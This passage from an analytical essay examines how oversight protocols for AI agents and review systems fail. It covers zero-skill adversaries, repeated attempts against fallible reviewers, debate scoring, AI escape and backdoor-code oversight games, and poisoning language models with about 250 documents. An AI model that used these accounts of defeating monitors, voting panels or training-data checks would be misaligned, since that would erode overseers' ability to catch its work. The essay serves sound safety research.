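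Making accounts harder to get protects the cap but mainly burdens newcomers. Gault reports that since January 2026, arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one, where an academic email address used to be enough. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) warned that verifying people without an institution might take a couple of weeks on the conference's platform. The notice appeared on 15 October and advised these people to register by the 16th, so an independent researcher who read it late might have missed the deadline.

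Some rules set different limits according to a person's record. The *2027 Author Guidelines* for CVPR, a computer vision conference, allow each author up to 25 papers, but only one of these can come from a team in which nobody has the publication record needed to serve as a reviewer. This makes new accounts much less useful to a spammer, because they have no publications. It also limits a team of honest newcomers to one paper, while an established researcher can submit 25.

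### Deposits of money and time

A deposit makes each failed attempt expensive. Suppose an adversary loses a deposit d whenever a reviewer rejects its work, and gains V when the work gets through. An attempt is worth making only if

p × V > (1 − p) × d

If p is 2%, a deposit of slightly more than 2% of V makes repeated attempts a losing strategy. An honest author whose work passes 90% of the time would lose only a tenth of the deposit on average, but would have to pay all of it in advance. A sum large enough to deter a company could exclude a student. The same sum might not deter an adversary that doesn't care about the cost or would gain a great deal from one success.

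Review systems more often require submitters to contribute time. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) limits the number of papers under review to what its reviewers can handle. Submitters have to supply a qualified reviewer or organiser for each paper, and papers without one enter a lottery for any remaining places. The policy followed a May 2026 cycle with about 17,000 submissions, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record.

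This rule keeps the amount of reviewing in line with the number of papers, so a flood of submissions can't reduce coverage as it did in the example with 500 submissions. But the 38% presumably includes many honest newcomers as well as spammers, and newcomers without a qualified colleague now depend on luck. The lottery also has to limit entries per person. Otherwise, someone with a hundred bad papers would get a hundred times as many entries as a newcomer with one good paper. ACL Rolling Review plans to mentor people who are not yet qualified to review, which would give newcomers another way in.

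STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a recorded talk of 20 to 30 minutes for every paper, given by an author and not generated by AI. Papers without a video count as withdrawn. Preparing a talk takes the author at least half an hour per submission, and much longer if the author doesn't understand the paper. Even if committee members split the talks equally, watching them would take each member about seven hours at an average of 25 minutes per talk, so reviewers don't have to watch them. But they can reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. That could catch authors who submit work they don't understand, but it could also penalise nervous speakers and people presenting in a second language.

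### Random audits

If random audits carry a penalty, the repeated-attempts formula also gives the adversary's chance of being caught, which rises with each bad submission. Suppose reviewers can check only 8% of submissions, but always recognise bad work they check and ban the sender. Somebody who tries to send fifty bad submissions has a 98% chance of being banned by the fiftieth. A small amount of checking can therefore deter people who submit often, even though most of their work goes unchecked. It does little against somebody who needs only one success, because a single bad submission has a 92% chance of going unchecked.

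arXiv introduced one-year bans in May 2026 for people who submit careless AI-written papers. The blog Economist Writing Every Day quotes its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, who said the penalties were largely meant to stop newcomers and bad actors from "trying repeatedly". A ban has this effect only if the person can't easily return under another name, so audits depend on identity checks as much as caps do. Somebody also has to investigate each case. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) reports doubts about whether arXiv's staff could do this on a large scale.

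An auditor doesn't have to check the whole paper. According to TMLR, a machine-learning journal, one of its editors-in-chief chose ten submissions that were about to be rejected and invited their authors to discuss the work. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about it. Because the papers were already headed for rejection, the result doesn't show how common the problem is among all submissions, but it suggests that a short conversation can reveal problems that aren't apparent from the text.

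An honest author's risk of a mistaken ban also grows with each paper checked. If one failed check leads to a ban and reviewers wrongly fail 1% of good papers, an author who submits two good papers a month has a 21% chance of being banned within a year when every paper is checked. With random checks on 8% of papers, the chance is about 2%. Requiring two failures before a ban, or allowing appeals, would protect honest authors, but appeals would take up more of the reviewers' time.

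### Applying the limits to AI agents

Identity is a harder problem with AI agents, because a developer can run thousands of copies of one model. A limit of three attempts per agent does little if a new copy can make a fourth. Counting attempts per task instead of per agent would prevent this, but the protocol would also have to detect tasks resubmitted under a different description.

A limit on attempts can also overload human reviewers. The software protocol sends a task to a person after too many failed repairs, which stops an agent from trying until the automated reviewers make a mistake. But agents could then send the person more tasks than they can check, such as 500 a day when the person can check only 40. Preventing this requires a second limit, on how many tasks the agents can start while earlier ones are waiting for a person.

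## How to measure structural weakness separately from skill

Most oversight experiments test one protocol against one kind of adversary, usually a language model instructed to cause trouble. When the protocol fails, the result doesn't show whether the adversary needed skill to break it, which is why the ETH Zurich experiment left that question open. Answering it requires testing more than one protocol against several adversaries of increasing skill, with the same measure of failure for all of them.

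### A ladder of adversaries

The tester picks one seat in the protocol, puts each of these participants in it in turn, and keeps everything else the same.

| Participant | Behaviour | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | An honest participant takes the seat | Nothing |
| Silent | Never responds | Nothing |
| Random | Picks each action by chance from a fixed list | Nothing |
| Scripted | Follows one simple behaviour, such as always reporting full confidence | Knowledge of the rules |
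| Weak model | Tries to make the protocol fail | Some ability to argue or plan |
| Strong model | Has the same instructions as the weak model | More of the same ability |

The tester should also add one participant that always approves and one that always objects. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a program that gave the same answer to every question scored near the top of several automatic benchmarks for language models.

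The zero-skill failure rate is how often the protocol fails against a zero-skill adversary, minus how often it fails with no adversary. Any further increase against a strong model is the rise with skill. The three parts add up to the total:

failure rate against a strong model = failure rate with no adversary + zero-skill failure rate + rise with skill

Silent, random and constant participants each give a different zero-skill failure rate. It is best to publish all of these rates rather than only the highest, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high.

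In principle, a protocol should fail at least as often against a skilled adversary as against a simple one, because the skilled adversary could copy the simple one. Suppose a silent participant stalls a group half the time, but a strong model stalls it only 30% of the time. Either the strong model has missed the simple attack of staying silent, or its training has made it reluctant to sabotage the group. A developer who tested only the strong model would think the protocol safer than it is.

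Running the whole ladder again with one rule changed then shows which of the failures depend on that rule.

### Two protocols that fail equally often

In this invented example, two groups of five reviewers check bad work. Each honest reviewer votes to reject it 90% of the time, independently of the others. Group A votes without discussion and rejects work if at least four members vote to reject it. Group B needs only three votes, but its members talk first, so a persuasive member can change the others' minds. A weak model in group B lowers each honest reviewer's chance of rejecting bad work to 85%, and a strong model lowers it to 70%. The table shows how often bad work gets through.

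| Fifth reviewer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8.1% | 0.9% |
| Votes at random | 19.8% | 2.8% |
| Silent, or always approves | 34.4% | 5.2% |
| Weak model | 34.4% | 11.0% |
| Strong model | 34.4% | 34.8% |

Against a strong model, both groups let through just over a third of the bad work. In group A, a silent member does as much damage as a strong model, so skill adds nothing to the zero-skill failure rate for silence, which is 26.3 percentage points. In group B, that rate is only 4.3 points, and skill adds another 29.6.

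Group A's developer should lower the threshold to three votes to cut the failure rate against any of these adversaries to at most 5.2%. Using less capable models would not help. Group B's developer can be somewhat reassured if current models are unpersuasive, but has to keep checking their persuasiveness as they improve. Banning discussion would also reduce group B's rate to 5.2%, but honest reviewers would lose whatever they learn from each other.

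The example leaves out good work, which a real test has to include. A rule that let any one reviewer reject the work would catch almost all bad work. But if each honest reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of good work, five of them would reject 41% of it under that rule, even with no adversary present.

### Choosing the control and defining "random"

Without the first row of the table, group A's zero-skill failure rate would appear to be 34.4 points instead of 26.3. The error can be much larger, since the groups in the ETH Zurich experiment failed more than half the time with no adversary.

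The control also needs an honest participant in the adversary's place. If the tester removed the fifth reviewer instead, the other four in group A would all have to reject the work, and they would fail to do so 34.4% of the time. A silent adversary would then appear to do no damage, because the control would fail just as often.

Some protocols have no honest version of the adversary's role. In a debate, for example, someone has to defend the false answer. The tester can instead record what the judge believes before the debate, which at least shows how much of the final accuracy the judge already had.

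"Random" also needs a precise definition. The random reviewer in the table approves or rejects with equal probability. If it chose equally among approving, rejecting and abstaining, group A's failure rate would be 24.7% instead of 19.8%. If it typed random characters and the protocol discarded them as invalid, the rate would be 34.4%, the same as with a silent reviewer. A published result should list the actions available to the random reviewer and the probability of each.

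The definition of "random" matters even more in a debate. Random letters would fool hardly anyone, but random sentences copied from earlier debates on the same subject might sound plausible. A debater that copies sentences relies on the skill of whoever wrote them, so it arguably belongs higher on the ladder.

### When structure and skill multiply

The three parts of the failure rate show how much of the failure is due to the rules and how much to the adversary only if the two don't affect each other, and they often do.

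Suppose a weak adversary gets bad work past a reviewer in 0.1% of attempts and a strong one does so in 5%, and that attempts are independent. The protocol allows either one attempt or fifty.

| | One attempt | Fifty attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Weak adversary | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| Strong adversary | 5.0% | 92.3% |

Allowing fifty attempts raises the weak adversary's success rate by about 5 percentage points and the strong adversary's by about 87. If the effects of the rule and of skill were additive, the strong adversary would succeed about 10% of the time with fifty attempts. The weak adversary's results alone would greatly understate how much this rule matters against a strong one.

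A severe structural failure can also hide the effect of skill. In the committee that needs five votes to stop a process, a silent member blocks every decision, so a persuasive one can't do more damage. If four votes are enough, silence alone is harmless, but a persuasive member can still block a decision by talking one colleague out of voting too. Skill matters only after this repair, so the tester has to repeat the strong-model test under the new rule as well as the zero-skill tests.

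### How many runs a test needs

A protocol that survives every run of a small test may still fail quite often. One that fails 11.3% of the time has a 5% chance of surviving 25 independent runs. After 25 clean runs, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore 11.3%, or 13.7% with a two-sided interval. Bringing that limit below 1% takes 299 clean runs by the one-sided method and 368 by the two-sided one. With one failure, the one-sided method needs 473 runs in total. Even if the failure rate is below 1%, an adversary with enough independent attempts will probably get through.

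The zero-skill failure rate takes more data to estimate because it is the difference between two uncertain rates. A tester needs about 435 runs with the adversary and 435 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. Using the same tasks in both conditions can reduce this number, because some tasks are harder than others with or without the adversary.

These figures assume that the runs are independent. Three hundred runs on ten tasks mostly measure how the protocol handles those ten tasks. Similarly, hundreds of human judges were not enough to determine the effect of speaking order from only four detective stories.

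Testing six participants under two versions of a rule, with 300 runs in each condition, takes 3,600 runs per protocol. A tester who can do fewer runs could start with the honest, silent and random participants, and stop to repair the protocol if it fails against them.

### Random input for computer programs

Software testers have used zero-skill adversaries since the 1980s. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) describe how one of them was using a computer over a phone line during a storm. Noise on the line added stray characters to the commands and crashed several programs. The researchers then wrote fuzz, a program that produces random characters, and fed its output to 88 standard programs on several versions of Unix. Between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung, depending on the version.

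Miller and colleagues defined "random" by stating which characters fuzz could produce and how long the input was, from 1,000 to 100,000 characters for most programs. Anyone could repeat a test exactly by giving fuzz the same starting number.

Random input still made programs fail thirty years later. *A new report fuzz testing*, a post on the DynInst_API mailing list, reported that when the study was repeated, 9 of 74 programs failed on Linux and 15 of 78 failed on FreeBSD.

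A program that survives random input can still have serious faults. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) compared random testing with guided testing. Guided testing detects when an input makes a program run a new part of its code, then tries variations of that input. They tested ten Linux programs, each in a version by human programmers and a new version by AI agents. Random testing found 11 separate failures and guided testing found 17, of which 4 were found by both.

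Three programs, grep, make and tac, passed all the random tests but failed guided ones. In grep, which searches text for patterns, each extra plus sign in a row can double the memory a pattern needs, so 27 of them can take more than 100 gigabytes. Anyone can type 27 plus signs, but the chance of them appearing at any given place in random printable text is about 1 in 10⁵³. Random tests are bad at finding attacks that are simple but very specific, so the ladder also needs scripted adversaries.

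Random testing found seven crashes that guided testing didn't, but the guided tool couldn't test `less`, the text-reading program where three of them occurred. Random testing also only switched options on and off from a prepared list, while guided testing could change the text of the commands as well. Part of the difference in results therefore comes from which actions each method allowed.

The two versions of tac show how changing a rule can remove a failure without improving the component that causes it. Both use the same pattern-handling library. The human-written version passed the library malformed patterns that made it crash or hang, while the AI-written version used a stricter syntax that rejected those patterns before they reached the library.

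Miller and colleagues counted only crashes and hangs as failures, so a program that printed nonsense would pass. A test of oversight that counted only stalled decisions would have the same gap, because a group that quickly approves everything never stalls. Shafique and colleagues studied an AI-written version of make, a program for building software. It passed more than twenty audits and all the tests its AI developers had written, even though it could build little more than a simple program. Only attempts to build real projects, including the Linux kernel, revealed what was missing.

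A protocol must therefore pass a zero-skill test to be safe. If a random participant can break it, it is unsafe wherever somebody might behave carelessly or a skilled adversary might copy the random behaviour. Passing is not sufficient, because the protocol may still fail against a simple script or a persuasive argument that no random process would produce.

### Perfect encryption and flawed messages

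Another way to isolate the rules is to assume that one component works perfectly. Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, assumed that nobody could break the encryption in a protocol for sending secret messages, so any weakness had to come from how the protocol used the encryption.

Encryption is like a locked box that only one person can open. Alice puts a secret in a box for Bob and writes her own name on the outside. To confirm that it arrived, Bob sends the secret back in a new box for whoever is named on the outside of the first. Zoe intercepts Alice's box, replaces Alice's name with her own, and sends it on. Bob follows the rules and returns the secret in a box that Zoe can open, so she can read it without picking a lock.

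Putting the sender's name inside the box, next to the secret, prevents this because Bob can then see that the names don't match. Dolev and Yao proved that this version is safe against anyone who can intercept messages, alter them and start conversations, as long as no one breaks the encryption.

They then added a second layer of encryption, which made the protocol unsafe again. Now the secret sits in a small box inside a larger one, which also holds the sender's name. Zoe can attack it as follows:

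1. She intercepts Bob's reply to Alice. It is a large box containing Bob's name and a small box with the secret, and only Alice can open either box.
2. She puts the whole reply into a new box for Alice, along with her own name, and sends it as if it were an ordinary message.
3. Alice opens the new box, sees Zoe's name and opens Bob's large box, treating it as the small box that the rules tell her to expect. She sends its contents back to Zoe in boxes that Zoe can open.
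4. Zoe now has the small box with the secret. She puts it in another box with her own name and sends it to Alice, who opens both and returns the secret.

Finding this attack took some ingenuity, but once someone has written down the steps, a script can carry them out. Using an attack may take much less skill than discovering it. Where possible, a tester should therefore turn each successful attack by a strong model into a script and see whether it works on new cases.

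Dolev and Yao also gave methods for deciding whether a given protocol in certain families is secure. Proving a protocol secure this way rules out every attack their assumptions allow, which no number of clean test runs can do.

A tester can apply the same idea to an oversight protocol by giving the judge an answer key for the small questions it has to decide. If the protocol still fails, the judge's mistakes can't be the reason. For example, the obfuscated argument with one false claim in 1,024 would usually defeat even this judge. If the failures disappear, the protocol needs a better judge than the real one.

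Results from a test with a perfect component hold only as far as the real component behaves like it. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008), in *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks*, note that a well-known protocol had previously been proved secure only under idealised assumptions about encryption, and they supply a proof that also covers a real implementation. Similarly, an oversight protocol that works with an answer key still needs to be tested with its actual judge.

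### Rating the effort behind an attack

Security laboratories describe an adversary's ability in more detail. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products, they assign points to an attack based on the resources it requires. In the general method that GlobalPlatform (2026) summarises, expertise ranges from 0 points for a layperson to 8 for several kinds of expert. Knowledge of the product ranges from 0 for public information to 11 for critical secrets. Time adds at most 19 points, for an attack that takes more than six months. The total is the attack potential, which FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment* divides into five levels: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High.

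This scale separates resources that the word "skill" lumps together. For example, writing a script that always reports full confidence takes some knowledge of the rules but no expertise, while flooding the system with ordinary submissions requires neither but may need many accounts. A test report could list these requirements for each adversary so readers know what "weak" means.

The guidance for some hardware also distinguishes between finding an attack and carrying it out. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices* adds the points for both stages. For AI oversight, it may be better to keep the two scores separate, because thousands of copies of a model could reuse an attack that one copy discovered.

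The attack potential rating describes how much effort a known attack takes, while the ladder measures how often a protocol fails against a given participant. Effort doesn't determine how often an attack succeeds, since one that takes years to discover might work every time and one that takes no effort might work once in a thousand tries.

Patel (October 2026) argues in *SoK* that buyers read too much into the certificates. Many evaluations look for publicly known weaknesses and then test the product against an attacker of basic potential, who has limited time, ordinary equipment and public knowledge. Buyers may imagine weeks of work by experts, and they can't learn otherwise from the certificate itself.

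Testing against a more capable imagined attacker doesn't remove the problem. Patel points to ROCA, a serious cryptographic flaw that researchers found in chips whose certificates claimed resistance to attackers of high potential. Researchers also defeated a certified device for entering bank card PINs by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire inside. The evaluators had apparently never considered such a cheap attack.

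An adversary ladder can miss weaknesses in a protocol. A strong model tests only the attacks it finds, and scripts test only the attacks somebody thought to write. A report that a protocol passed should therefore name every adversary it faced and every action those adversaries could take. It should also give the version of the protocol's rules, because a later change could bring back an old failure.

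### Scoring honesty and persuasion

Some protocols make an AI agent argue for an answer in front of a judge, and a persuasive agent can win with either a true answer or a false one. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure of how much such a protocol favours the truth. They run each question once with the agent arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Let T be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the agent has argued for it, and let F be the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the agent has argued for that. The agent score difference is

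log T − log F

If T is 0.8 and F is 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is 0.29. A positive value means the agent earns more by telling the truth, and zero means it earns the same either way.

The agent score difference is often more informative than the judge's accuracy. When Sudhir and colleagues let one model choose which answer to defend, it chose the true one more than 90% of the time, so a judge that believed whatever the model said would also be right more than 90% of the time. But that judge would believe a lie just as readily, so the agent score difference would be zero.

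The measure therefore cancels out persuasion that works equally well for true and false answers, but it doesn't show how often a lie succeeds. If T is 0.4 and F is 0.3, the difference is again 0.29, although the judge gives the lie half as much credence as when F was 0.6. The difference matters most when a developer is training a model to prefer honesty. When a model might lie regardless of its reward, F matters more, so a tester should publish T and F as well as the difference.

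The score also includes what the judge already knew. Sudhir and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini as a judge on 100 school mathematics questions, using a related formula that ranges from −2 to 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Change from judging alone |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.235 | – |
| One argument from one agent | 1.229 | −0.006 |
| Judge questions one agent | 0.283 to 0.367 | −0.952 to −0.868 |
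| Debate | 1.366 to 1.423 | +0.131 to +0.188 |

Most of debate's score comes from the judge's own ability to answer the questions. The last column better measures what each protocol contributes, and it shows the harm from questioning a single agent much more clearly. This result also depends on having a control.

Sudhir and colleagues also asked whether a protocol would keep working as agents became more capable. They measured capability with an expected agent score, which averages the agent's rewards for arguing each side and gives more weight to the side with the higher reward. In debate, agents with higher expected scores had higher agent score differences. The researchers took this as a sign, though not a guarantee, that debate would continue to favour honesty.

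That result is weaker than it looks, because the two measures use the same judgements. When identical debaters write simultaneously, the judge reads the same debate whichever of them counts as the agent, so F is always 1 − T. If T rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the agent score difference rises from 0 to 1.6 and the expected agent score from −0.50 to −0.29. Both would also rise if the questions became easier. The comparison also covered only five combinations of models and tools.

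A ladder can avoid this problem if the tester ranks the adversaries beforehand, using evidence from outside the test. For instance, the tester could measure each model's persuasiveness on unrelated questions, then see how T and F change from one model to the next. But the models would still be lying because they were instructed to. Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how well such models imitate a system that is dishonest for its own reasons.

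### AI judges as stand-ins for people

Human judges make a ladder expensive, which is a reason to consider replacing them with AI. Carro, Mester and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by language models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026).

Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the statements, and the judge chose again. The judge's first answer served as the control. The AI judges in this table had no instructions about what to believe.

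| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The study's title slightly overstates the contrast, because one of the AI judges improved. Most of the AI judges were also far more accurate than the people, even after the debate. The people had more room to improve, partly because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the general topic.

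To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues also told AI judges to hold a true or false belief about each topic, so that they started close to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed. But a model that keeps a false belief after a debate may be following its instructions, so it isn't closely comparable to a person who refuses to change their mind.

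For a ladder, the direction of each change matters more than which judge is most accurate. A researcher who used Gemma as a stand-in for human judges would conclude that debate lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points, but it raised people's accuracy by about 16. Using GPT-5.2 would at least give the right direction. A stand-in has to respond to each adversary as people do, and a judge can be accurate or generally agree with people without doing so. Khan and colleagues found a similar mismatch in how judges responded when the two sides swapped places on the page.

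AI judges are still useful for trying out many versions of a protocol cheaply. The researcher can then repeat a few important conditions, such as the control, a scripted adversary and a strong model, with human judges. If each person judged one case, detecting a 10-point change in accuracy near 50% would take about 390 people per condition, or about 1,170 for these three. That is more than twice as many people as took part in all five human experiments by Carro and colleagues combined.

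If the finished protocol will use an AI judge, the judge in the tests is no longer a stand-in and should be the exact version the developer plans to deploy. A developer who switches to a newer model needs to run the ladder again, even if the new model scores higher on every benchmark.

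## What stronger models, more judges and more data do and do not fix

Testing a protocol against a ladder of adversaries takes thousands of runs, so it is tempting to rely on scale instead. A scaling-based reassurance is an argument that oversight is safe because of how capable models are now, or because of how overseers, judges or data will grow. It comes in three forms:

- Models are too weak to defeat oversight.
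- Overseers become more capable along with the models they oversee.
- A few bad inputs matter less as the number of judges or the amount of data grows.

### Who relies on these arguments

Safety frameworks depend heavily on models being weak. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines capability levels at which a model could do serious harm without precautions. If tests show that a model has reached none of them, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment, because the model should lack the capabilities needed to cause severe harm. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High capability level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development.

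This is reasonable up to a point, because developers don't have to stop a model from doing something it can't do, and they can test its abilities more easily than its intentions.

A model reaches one of Google's levels when it understands its own situation and can get around "basic oversight mechanisms" well enough that, without further precautions, Google can't rule out a significant loss of human control. From then on, Google periodically assesses the risk from misalignment and may consider the model's tendencies and the defences around it.

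Plans for controlling much stronger AI rely on overseers that improve. A model that people trust checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Shah and colleagues call this bootstrapping. The approach is plausible because overseers benefit from the same technical advances as the models they check, and because checking work is often easier than doing it.

Adding judges to a voting panel dilutes the influence of a bad judge, but it helps much less if the number of bad judges grows in proportion to the panel. Suppose one judge approves everything, the others each reject bad work 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority then approves 36% of bad work in a panel of three, 5.6% in a panel of nine and 0.3% in a panel of 21. If a third of the judges in every panel approve everything, the figures are 36%, 34% and 30%.

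Research on poisoning, which means adding bad examples to a model's training data, has often assumed something similar. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies assumed an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which would make attacks less practical as training sets grow. Google's framework doesn't make this argument, and its suggested security measures include checking training data for signs of tampering.

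### What a weak model can still break

A model's weakness protects a protocol only if breaking the protocol requires an ability the model lacks. The table applies this to several protocols.

| Protocol | What is enough to defeat it | Does a model's weakness help? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a process takes a unanimous vote | A member that never answers | No |
| Any serious objection halts the work | A reviewer that always objects | No |
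| A panel of judges shares a blind spot | Bad work produced at random, some of which falls into the blind spot | No, for that part of the work |
| Agents adopt the answer with the highest reported confidence | A script that always reports full confidence | Very little |
| A fallible reviewer allows unlimited attempts | Persistence | Partly, since a weaker model needs more attempts |
| Debaters make arguments too long to check | Enough knowledge to write a plausible argument with a hidden flaw | Yes, until models have that knowledge |
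| Reviewers talk before they vote | Persuasiveness | Yes, until models are persuasive enough |

An argument from inability can still work when the oversight protocol doesn't, because a model has to produce something harmful before oversight can miss it. A model too weak to design a dangerous weapon is still too weak when a committee approves everything it produces. The argument fails when the harm, like defeating the protocol, takes no ability. An agent can delete the wrong files by accident, and a carelessly written medical program can send sick patients home. Developers who argue from inability therefore need to establish whether the model is unable to do the harm or only unable to defeat oversight deliberately.

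A model that doesn't understand its own situation stays below Google's level for stealth, even if the basic oversight around it fails whenever an agent doesn't respond. If the model reaches none of the other levels either, Google's framework treats its risk as acceptable. That is reasonable for deliberate sabotage and harms that take great skill, but it doesn't show that the oversight would catch an ordinary mistake.

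In at least one area, cybersecurity, inability can no longer serve as a safety argument. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

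OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes several layers of protection: training models to behave as intended, isolating them, blocking harmful uses and monitoring what they do. An adversary has to get through every layer, so a fault in one need not defeat the whole system. As with a panel of judges, though, extra layers help less if they fail in the same cases.

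### Oversight as a game between unequal players

To find out whether overseers keep up, researchers have to measure how much each side gains from being more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this by having language models play games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to prevent it. They gave each model two Elo ratings for each game, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

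overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

The overseer wins half the time when the two ratings are equal, and 9% of the time when the attacker's rating is 400 points higher.

The researchers then compared each model's rating in a game with its general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena score. They expected the rating to rise linearly with general ability between two plateaus. On the lower plateau, a model can't really play the game, and a slightly smarter model can't either. On the upper plateau, a model already plays as well as the game allows.

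Engels and colleagues tested the idea by having language models write programs to play a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 1, 6, 11 or 16, and keeps doing so, is certain to win. Once a model finds this strategy, more intelligence doesn't improve its play. The results roughly followed the predicted shape.

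A structural failure would also produce a plateau. If one member can stall a committee by staying silent, even the weakest attacker succeeds, and a more capable overseer does no better because it can't supply the missing vote.

The four main games were closer to real oversight. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer through discussion and voting. In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, an overseer inspects a program for a hidden flaw. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping its developer, and a third model narrates the story and decides whether the AI escaped.

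| Game | Effect of greater ability on attackers | Effect of greater ability on overseers | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Improve | Improve faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | No clear change | Improve | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Improve quickly | Improve slightly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Little change | Improve | 9.4% |

In three of the four games, overseers gained more from general ability than attackers did, which supports the hope that oversight will keep up. Attackers gained more in Backdoor Code, but only because smarter models were more likely to produce a flaw that worked. Overseers caught working flaws about as often whether a weaker or a stronger model had written them.

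### Overseeing a strong model in stages

The last column of the table assumes that oversight can happen in several stages, with each model overseeing a somewhat stronger one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every stage has to succeed, so they multiply the stages' chances of success and look for the number of stages that gives the highest overall chance.

More stages make each step easier but add more chances to fail. The next table applies their formula to an overseer facing a model 800 points above it in general ability. It assumes that each point of general ability adds one point to an attacker's or overseer's rating in the game.

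| Number of stages | Success if the game favours neither side | Success if overseers have a 400-point advantage at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33.3% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27.0% |

Stages help here only when the game already favours the overseer, and too many make things worse. The rules can provide this advantage, for instance by giving the overseer information that the attacker can't change.

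A structural failure does more damage when people repeat the same protocol at every stage. If the protocol has a 5% chance of failing at each stage regardless of the models' abilities, and the failures are independent, ten stages will all succeed at most 60% of the time. Changing the rule that causes the failure can raise that limit, but using stronger overseers can't.

The estimates for the four games also go beyond the data. The models' general scores ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so the largest observable gap was 274 points. To estimate success at a gap of 400 points, the researchers extended the fitted lines and assumed that neither side would plateau. They tested models available in early 2025 and told them which role to play. The results are better evidence about which side gains more from ability than about how often oversight of a much stronger model would succeed.

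### Whether the rules or the task explain the spread

At a 400-point gap, oversight succeeded an estimated 51.7% of the time in Debate, only 1.7 points more often than if the judge had picked a side at random. The estimates for the other three games were within about four points of each other, the lowest being 9.4%. Debate's higher rate doesn't show that it is far safer, because random players almost never win the other games.

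A judge who guesses is right 50% of the time because the rules offer two answers and guarantee that one is right. With four answers, guessing would be right only 25% of the time, though the judge would know just as much. So much of the spread probably comes from the rules, not from debate making the judge better at finding the truth.

The rest is harder to divide between rules and task, because the games differ in both. In Debate, however, Engels and colleagues used the same rules with four sets of questions. More capable judges did better on three sets but hardly any better on the fourth, which had yes-or-no questions. The task therefore matters even when the rules stay the same, though the size of the difference is uncertain because each set had only 20 questions.

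There is less evidence about changing the rules while keeping the task the same. Wargames tried limiting the number of actions and telling the narrator to be strict, and neither made much difference. These tests were meant to show whether stronger attackers would start to do better, not to find rules that would help the overseer.

Backdoor Code would suit such a test. The attacker had up to five tries to produce a working flaw, and the overseer's verdict was the majority of five judgements by the same model. Using the same programs each time, researchers could allow the attacker only one try or take the five judgements from different models. They could also add an attacker that changes the program at random, to measure how often an attack succeeds without skill.

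### A fixed number of bad documents

Souly and colleagues tested dilution by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They added 100, 250 or 500 bad documents to the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Here the behaviour was producing meaningless text.

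The attack did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked on models of every size and had similar effects on each. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. If their effect had depended on their share of the data, it should have been much weaker in the larger model.

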